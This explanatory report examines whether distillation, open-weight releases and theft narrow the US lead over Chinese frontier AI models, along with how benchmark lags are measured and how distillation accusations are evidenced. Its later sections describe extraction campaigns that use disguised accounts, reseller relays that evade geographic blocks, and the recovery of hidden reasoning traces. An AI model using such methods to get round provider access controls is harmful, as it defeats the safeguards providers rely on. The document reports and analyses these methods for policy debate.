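# Do open-weight releases and intellectual property theft shift the US lead over China in frontier AI models?

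## The claim and the terms it uses

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies have led since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and most observers now put Chinese companies months behind. A common view in Washington is that the gap is this small because Chinese developers copy, by learning from models that others release openly, training their own systems on the answers of closed American models, and sometimes stealing intellectual property. This view bears on how tightly the United States should restrict China's access to chips and models, and on whether it could slow its own AI development without losing the lead to China.

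The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA make the strongest official version of the claim in a joint advisory issued on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They call training on American models' outputs "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy.

The account bundles several premises, and a reader can accept some while rejecting others:

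- The United States leads in frontier models.
- Its lead is a matter of months.
- Chinese developers keep the lead short by copying.
- They copy through open releases, through distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and through theft.
- The United States should therefore restrict their access to chips, to models or to both.
- If American developers slowed down, China would take the lead. (Some people who accept everything above deny this.)

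Whether the United States leads depends partly on how leadership is measured. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Lauryn Williams (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that price and openness also count, and warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. There is rough agreement on the size of the lead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put it at months rather than years in an interview that TechCentral.ie summarised in January (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

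The premise about copying is the hard one to assess because it is a claim about causes. A US official told Reuters, in a report AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. How close the models are can't settle this. Even SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, includes the caveat that convergence does not establish causation.

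The policy premises also don't follow automatically from the factual ones, because people who disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese companies can still want similar export controls. Anthropic argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and that extraction at scale itself takes advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for restricting chips. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, replied in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that he would not call distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' results. He still thinks restricting chip sales would achieve far more than trying to block distillation.

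### How developers make a frontier model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a relatively short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

Training starts with pretraining. The developer has the model predict the next word fragment throughout an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, post-training turns the base model into something that can write code, reason and use tools.

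Post-training has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example answers and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer sets tasks with checkable results, such as a math problem with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way often produce long step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the answer.

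Developers can copy a rival's model more directly through SFT than through RL, because the examples in SFT can come from anywhere, including the rival's model. In RL the model has to learn from its own attempts, and Lambert points out that generating them takes most of the computing power. A rival's model can still give limited help with RL by writing tasks and grading answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using its model Claude for both.

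All of this takes compute, the processing power, mostly from AI chips, that developers use to build and run models. Developers with less compute run fewer experiments, do smaller training runs and serve fewer users, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, so a follower that already knows which ideas work might hope to save a lot. However, MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

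Developers offer models as either closed or open-weight. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's servers, and customers use it through an app or an API without access to the weights. An API is an interface that lets other software send requests to the model and receive its answers. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further. The term "open-weight" covers only the weights, and many developers do not release the training data or code.

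### The developers

On the American side, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Anthropic makes Claude and does not offer commercial access to it in China. Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook, became known in AI for Llama, a family of models whose weights it let others download.

DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund, is the Chinese company best known abroad, for its R1 model. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), the company announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026; the model has 2.8 trillion weights and was by far the largest open-weight model at that point. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes GLM. MiniMax and StepFun are smaller start-ups with their own models. The American agencies accuse all six companies of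 illicit distillation.

### What passes to the follower

Copying here covers open releases, distillation and theft. They differ in what the follower gets.

An open release provides a finished model, and often a paper describing how its makers built it. A follower can lawfully use the model the same day, within the terms of its licence. So many of the strong open models are Chinese that China no longer fits the role of follower very well here. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on relations with China, says that Chinese laboratories developed architectural and training advances that are now industry standards, and that the open ecosystem helps them work close to the frontier despite scarce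 compute.

Distillation yields only samples of a model's behaviour. A developer sends the teacher model a large number of requests, keeps the good answers and trains a student model on them. Reuters recounts a small case that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen further. The original technical meaning of distillation is narrower, and requires the student to learn to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible continuation. Lambert notes that the APIs of closed models don't expose the information this requires, and he prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data.

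Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The accusations concern illicit distillation, which means distilling a closed model at scale without permission, usually through disguised accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Developers in China often get around the geographic blocks through transfer stations, which are resellers that relay requests to American models and hide where the requests come from. Many ordinary customers also use these relays, so traffic through one does not prove distillation.

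Theft would give the follower what the developer meant to keep secret. Stolen weights would give it the complete model without months of sampling and retraining. Stolen documents might reveal a training method or which experiments failed. The campaigns that Anthropic described took model outputs but not weights.

Know-how also spreads lawfully. Epoch AI lists researchers gossiping, researchers changing employers, and teams reconstructing methods from public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other laboratories followed within months, and knowing that such a model was possible probably helped them. It would be wrong to count all of this as theft, but leaving it out would credit distillation with progress that came from elsewhere.

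Public debate confuses the channels. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memorandum about distillation. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) described campaigns to extract capabilities from American systems, while Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreigners breaking into American networks. The agencies' September advisory also confuses the channels, to a lesser degree, by listing GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had released that model's weights for anyone to use.

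### From Llama to the accusations of 2026

The United States introduced its first broad export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Some experts at the time estimated that American technology was at least three years ahead of China's, according to Chow (2026), *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

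The early argument about copying was about what American companies gave away. Meta released Llama in 2023, first to approved researchers and then to nearly everyone, and Chinese teams quickly began using it. That autumn, the Beijing start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi model but trained the weights itself.

Attention moved to distillation after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon afterwards. In February 2026, OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of efforts to "free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). Anthropic followed on 23 February with public accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic competes with these companies and has consistently supported export controls. It is well placed to know what happened on its own servers, but much less so to judge how far the data improved another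 company's model.

A House committee advanced a bill on 22 April that would authorise sanctions for extracting American models, and Kratsios signed his memorandum the next day, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, welcomed both steps in *AI Distillation Attacks* but wanted further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. In July, new models from Moonshot and Alibaba led Chow to write that the US lead had "seemingly" shrunk to weeks. The agencies published their advisory in September.

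China's commerce ministry responded within a day. A spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). A commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as a sign of American unease about Chinese open-source models.

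### One premise, two conclusions

People who agree that Chinese developers copy draw opposite lessons from it.

Some conclude that China cannot lead. Kratsios wrote in his memorandum that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", and only appear comparable on selected tests. Epoch AI makes a similar but more cautious argument. It argues that a laboratory with little compute can invent better methods, reproduce other laboratories' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Only invention gives it a chance of overtaking, while the other two mainly help it catch up, which makes it easier to overtake later. Epoch AI doubts that all three together can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

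The absolute version of the claim, that a student model can never surpass its teacher, looks wrong. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he believes this was in good part because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) accepts that Chinese models are distilled but argues that the memorandum's claim of inferiority was true a few months earlier and no longer holds consistently, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. The conclusion that followers cannot take the lead is justified only if copying is nearly all they do.

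Others conclude that no lead lasts. David Rosenthal argued on his blog, dshr (2026), that distillers can spread their requests across every closed model that has the skill they want, and that they need fewer exchanges as they get closer. To support the second point, he compares Anthropic's counts of over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax and only 150,000 for DeepSeek. This is weak evidence, because the counts show what Anthropic detected, not what either company needed to catch up. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* cites the speed of imitation, noting that Z.ai released GLM-5, an "Opus-like model", within a week of Claude Opus 4.6. It adds that nothing suggests GLM-5 borrowed from Opus, so leads can be short for reasons other than copying.

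An older form of the argument appears in a leaked 2023 Google memo, whose author wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting defence against competitors. *Moats are still shallow, stakes are much higher*, a Times Higher Education essay, defends the memo on the ground that the frontier lead stayed at roughly three to six months over a year and a half. But if both sides are improving, the leader has to keep advancing to hold that lead. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford raises the separate worry of whether the leader can keep paying for this, since copying lets rivals undercut companies that must recoup billions in training costs. He adds that a distilled model gives the follower a better start on its next one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that copiers can never lead.

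The disagreement matters most for whether the US should slow down. If Chinese progress depends on learning from new American models, an American pause would slow both countries, and the US would give up less by pausing than it seems. If Chinese developers can advance without those models and copying only saves them time, they could catch up during a pause and then move ahead. People who believe that no lead lasts may still disagree about pausing. Some will want to move as fast as possible because any pause uses up a lead of only months, while others will ask what risks are worth taking for such a short-lived advantage.

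## Measuring how far Chinese models trail

Most claims about how far China trails come from a simple calculation. Someone takes a Chinese model's score on a test, finds the first day on which an American model scored at least as well, and counts the days in between. This lag is easier to interpret than a difference in points, but it depends heavily on the choice of test and, more than one might expect, on the choice of dates.

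### Subtracting the dates

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made this calculation for open-weight models on 3 December 2026. He took the scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, which puts old and new models on a common scale. For Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro the steps were:

1. Kimi scored 337, more than any other open-weight model.
2. The first publicly available closed model to score that much was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.
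3. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days later. This is the lag at release.
4. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on 1 December, and 177 days behind on 3 December.

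Let F(t) be the best score any publicly available leading model had reached by day t, and let T(s) be the first day on which F(t) was at least s. A follower released on day r with score s has a lag at release of r − T(s). If no better follower has appeared by a later day d, the lag on that day is d − T(s).

The second number grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every four months, and each one is two months behind when it appears. The lag climbs from two months to six, then falls back to two at the next release. It is two months if measured only at launches and four if averaged over time. Both figures are correct, but news stories tend to appear at launches, when the lag is shortest.

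The measured lag also depends on which date counts as the Chinese model's release. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November. Counting from October shortens Raschka's 64-day lag to between 30 and 60 days. October is the better date for comparing the two countries because Moonshot had the model by then.

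The measured lag can also jump, because F(t) rises in steps. A follower that scores one point more than an old American model is matched to the next American release, which may have come months later. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days behind when it came out on 20 January 2025. Counting back 130 days gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The other launch lags he gives are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 95 for Kimi K3. It is hard to see a steady trend in these figures.

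### The gap on Epoch's index since 2023

Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum, so no single benchmark can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, more than 50 according to SCSP. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. The index can place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

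The scores are estimates, and they shift slightly when new results come in. OpenAI's o3 scores 146.76 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 147.06 in another. The uncertainty around a single model is often several points. GPT-5.2, for example, scores 152, with a range from 149 to 157.

Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The data run to December 2025.

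The gap has varied considerably around the average. SCSP estimated from Epoch AI's chart that it was about 26 points in September 2023 and about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI's own scores for January 2025 are 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 and 139.3 for R1.

After that the gap widened again. The best Chinese score hardly moved in the second half of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.3 in July, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December. Over the same months the best American score rose from 150 with GPT-5 to 154 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, leaving a gap of almost nine points. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145.3 in April 2025, so by mid-November China was at least seven months behind.

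In the most recent comparison on this index, SCSP gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 a score of 158. The gap has therefore shrunk from 26 points to three, grown to nine, and shrunk again to five. China closed most of the gap before 2025, and it has fluctuated since.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap equals a little over four months. This conversion is rough. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI reports an average gap of eight points and an average lag of four months, but eight points at 14 a year would be seven months. The mismatch probably arises partly because the frontier rises in steps. A new American model often scores well above the level that a follower later matches, and the gap in points includes that excess while the time lag does not.

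Gaps given as percentages are harder still to interpret. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, that put the gap at 6% in June, 9% in May, and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages are differences in score, which shrink as both sides approach the top of a test, whether or not the follower is fewer months behind. A 3% gap might mean a few weeks on one benchmark and a year on another.

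### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. In April CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind.

CAISI's scoring uses the same exam logic as Epoch AI's index but applies it to individual tasks. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together, gives equal weight to five subject areas, and converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of solving a given task are about 14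 times as high. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two estimates differ because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests.

CAISI is part of a government that has accused DeepSeek of illicit distillation, and its parent department also administers export controls. There are still reasons to take its result seriously. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own figure on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. However, outsiders can't inspect PortBench, the programming test on which V4 Pro did especially badly.

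Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall level matched that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind at release. On cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, released in February, and so was about four months behind. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of two newer Claude models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight coding model at the time but measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

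CAISI and its British counterpart then tested Kimi K3 together, on cybersecurity only. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests:

- ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. It never reached the most serious outcome, running any code it likes on the target. The strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
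- "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5.

The two institutes called this assessment preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber level from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models.

British results over a longer period suggest that the gap has narrowed somewhat. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. In December UK AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out roughly four months after Mythos 5, and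 the institute judged that the gap had "broadly held".

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks accounts for much of the spread. On CAISI's three maths benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, they scored 42% and 78%. Tests on which all models score near 100% can't be used to distinguish them, and including many such tests in an average makes the trailing model look closer to the leader.

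Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail also vary by subject. *Open-weight models* lists a gap of four months in general in May 2026, about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September, and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. The cybersecurity estimate is based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 sound much better, but they don't contradict Epoch AI's. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai found that only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3 among the models it tested on ExploitBench. A model can rank third and still be half a year behind if the top two are far enough ahead.

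In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Still, the estimate is close to Epoch AI's general estimate from May.

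#### Training towards the test

Developers know the popular benchmarks and can train on similar problems, which raises scores more than it raises general ability. They also choose which results to publish. Moonshot listed 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

CAISI's programming results are consistent with such training but don't establish it. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test, against 81% for GPT-5.5. On the non-public PortBench, it scored 44% against 78%. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored nearly the same as V4 Pro on both tests, with 73% and 41%. PortBench may simply be a harder test that separates strong models from weaker ones, wherever they come from. Either way, users who bring new and difficult problems will see a larger gap than the public benchmarks suggest.

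Small details of the test set-up also affect scores. CAISI ran its maths tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and found scores 5% to 10% lower without it.

#### Benchmarks belong to an era

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to drawing one continuous line. Writing for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, they argue that people design each benchmark to distinguish between the models of the time, developers then work on it until most models do well, and people lose interest in it. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). At the start of each era, one closed developer finds something new and jumps ahead. The others then work out what it did and close the gap.

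They tested the models of each era on that era's tests, and found that with each new era, open models took half as long to match the first closed model. Comparing models within eras makes sense, and it helps explain the swings on Epoch AI's index, where R1 brought China close just after reasoning models appeared. The halving is less certain, because three eras give only two comparisons and the open model in the first era was Meta's Llama 2, which is American. Also, by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, the leading developer has usually released a better one.

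#### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability add up over a long job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time. At 99.5%, it will finish about 61% of the time. Two such models would score almost the same on a short benchmark.

*别再问追没追上* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu whose title means roughly "stop asking whether they've caught up", also argues that Chinese models are close to Western ones on short tasks but lose information or go off track in work that spans many files, tools and hours. It estimates that they need one to two years to catch up on such complex programming. Its evidence is mostly user reports, some about small models run on home computers. One user's Qwen model lost track of which folder it was working in when its memory filled up, then finished the job once it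 had more memory. Reports like this are weak evidence about the largest Chinese models.

The simulated network test gives firmer evidence. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. All three would score the same on a measure that counted only whether a model ever succeeded.

#### "Open" and "Chinese" are different groups

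Many estimates compare open models with closed ones, and journalists then report them as comparisons between China and the United States. This is roughly right at the end of 2026 because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it was wrong in 2023 and 2024, when Meta's Llama models were among the strongest open ones. That helps explain why Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open models were only three months behind on average, while its average for Chinese models since 2023 was seven months.

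Some Chinese models are also not open-weight. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through an API, so a count of open-weight models leaves it out. If Chinese companies start keeping their best models closed, the open-weight lag will grow even if China falls no further behind.

#### Models that nobody outside can test

All these figures use models that developers have released or given to testers. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The public figures understate the real lag between laboratories by however much longer American companies wait to release a model than Chinese ones do. If an American company typically holds a finished model for four months and a Chinese company for one, the real lag is three months longer than the public one.

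No outsider knows how long companies wait before releasing their models. American companies may wait longer, since Axios reports that some of them have slowed releases over security risks while Chinese laboratories keep releasing theirs. If so, the lag between public releases understates how far Chinese laboratories trail in what they can build, and it could shrink further just because American companies become more cautious.

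### When will China match today's best model?

A lag of three months doesn't mean that China will match today's best American model in three months. Kimi's 93-day lag is the time between an American model reaching a score of 337 and Kimi matching it. Claude Fable 5.2 already stood at 368 that day, and the chart doesn't show when a Chinese model will reach that score. The past lag is a good forecast only if Chinese developers get from 337 to 368 as fast as American developers did.

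Dividing the gap in scores by the rate at which Chinese models are improving gives a rough forecast of when they will close it. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was five points behind Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. The best Chinese score had risen by about 13 points over the previous year. At that pace, closing the gap would take four and a half months, until about the start of December. At half that pace, it would take nine months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and it scored above Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used. The two indices aren't interchangeable, but a simple extrapolation would have predicted a slightly later date than when China caught up with Fable 5.

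Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the gap could widen to as much as nine months, and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast, so the shorter lags measured most recently don't rule it out. For a government considering a pause, the future gap is what matters, and past lags are an imperfect guide to it because observers measured them while both countries kept releasing models.

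### The estimates side by side

The lags for GLM-5.2 and for Kimi K3.1 Pro on cybersecurity are subtractions of release dates. The other results are the sources' own.

| Date of estimate | Measure | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch index (Epoch AI) | Open-weight and closed | 3 months on average |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch index (Epoch AI) | Chinese and American since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
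| May 2026 | Tests in five subjects (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch index (Epoch AI) | Open-weight and closed since January | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | General tests (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months at release |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months at release |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
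| September 2026 | Length of tasks, by Mozilla (Tom's Hardware) | Open-weight and closed | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Open-weight and closed | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at weights release, 93 days on 3 December |
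| December 2026 | Simulated networks (UK AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months at release |

For publicly released models at the end of 2026, a reasonable estimate of China's lag is three to seven months. It is nearer three months on broad public benchmarks and nearer seven on unfamiliar problems and some specialised skills. The lag on very long tasks may well fall outside this range. A figure of a few weeks is possible only on a favourable index, counted from the day of a strong Chinese launch. The gap in what laboratories can build, as opposed to what they sell, is probably towards the upper end, because American companies seem to be holding more back.

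## Checking the evidence that models were copied

Test scores can't show whether Chinese developers copied. For distillation, nearly all the evidence comes from the American companies whose models served as teachers. Their accusations contain four claims:

1. Someone collected a closed model's answers in bulk.
2. That person or group worked for a particular Chinese company.
3. The company trained a model on the answers.
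4. The training made the model noticeably better.

Account records can show who collected a model's answers, and sometimes that they trained another model on them. Finding out whether the training helped requires experiments, because no log can show how good the new model would have been without the data.

### Account records

The best evidence is a provider's own records, which show which account sent each request, from what network address, who paid for it and what it contained. In February, Anthropic identified who was behind three campaigns "with high confidence" by comparing network addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

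Anthropic linked some campaigns to a company more closely than others. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched request details from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training, and found that the timing fitted MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly, so the roadmap match is stronger evidence than the switch.

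Records like these usually show little about what a customer did with the answers, but the requests can make one purpose much more likely than others. Few businesses need to send tens of thousands of variations on one narrow task from hundreds of coordinated accounts, though a company that tests models might.

Sometimes a provider's records show part of the training process. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had Claude write software for distillation and then start and monitor training runs. Zhipu used Claude to filter training data, write tasks and judge the outputs of Zhipu's own models. A provider that sees this kind of work learns a good deal about what its model's answers are used for. Anthropic may have relied on similar records when it stated that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and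 3.7, but it doesn't explain the basis for that statement.

Outsiders can't check any of this evidence, which is its main weakness. Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but its post gives descriptions and totals without any records that another investigator could examine. Companies have decent reasons to withhold records, including customers' privacy and the risk of teaching others how to avoid detection, but readers still have to trust a company that competes with those it accuses.

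OpenAI's disclosure of 30 September requires more trust than most. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one pattern, and by 28 July, when it stopped the operation, it suspected 15,000 users. An average of four prompts per user would not look suspicious on a single account, so the case depends on the accounts behaving alike. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but left open whether all the activity was connected. It gave no technical evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which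 is a weaker claim than saying that Moonshot trained a model on the results.

### Matching reports from several companies

Evidence is stronger when two providers with separate customers and records report the same thing, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. Moonshot is the best example. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that people working for Moonshot had recovered reasoning traces that the providers keep hidden, and both observed this in the summer of 2026. Outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar weakness in August, which independently supports the reports about the method but not about who used it.

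The two companies also agree about DeepSeek. OpenAI sent its memo to the House China committee on 12 February. The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access US AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". OpenAI also reported seeing accounts associated with DeepSeek employees working on ways around its access restrictions. Neither statement includes the volume of outputs obtained.

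Google's security researchers have also published a threat tracker that covers distillation. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, cited it in testimony to the House committee in April. He said that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies.

However, the reports are not fully independent. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, and OpenAI passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If one company attributes a network to Moonshot and the others accept that, three reports may rest on one company's judgement. The American agencies probably drew on some of the same company records for their advisory.

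### Evidence from the models themselves

Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Distillation could cause this, but so could ordinary pretraining, because the web contains many conversations in which ChatGPT gives its name.

Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. When Moonshot's Kimi calls itself Claude, the answer may therefore have come from Claude. To rule this out, testers have to download the weights and run the model on their own machines. If a model gives its own name, that doesn't show that it wasn't copied, since its developer can easily remove other names from the training data.

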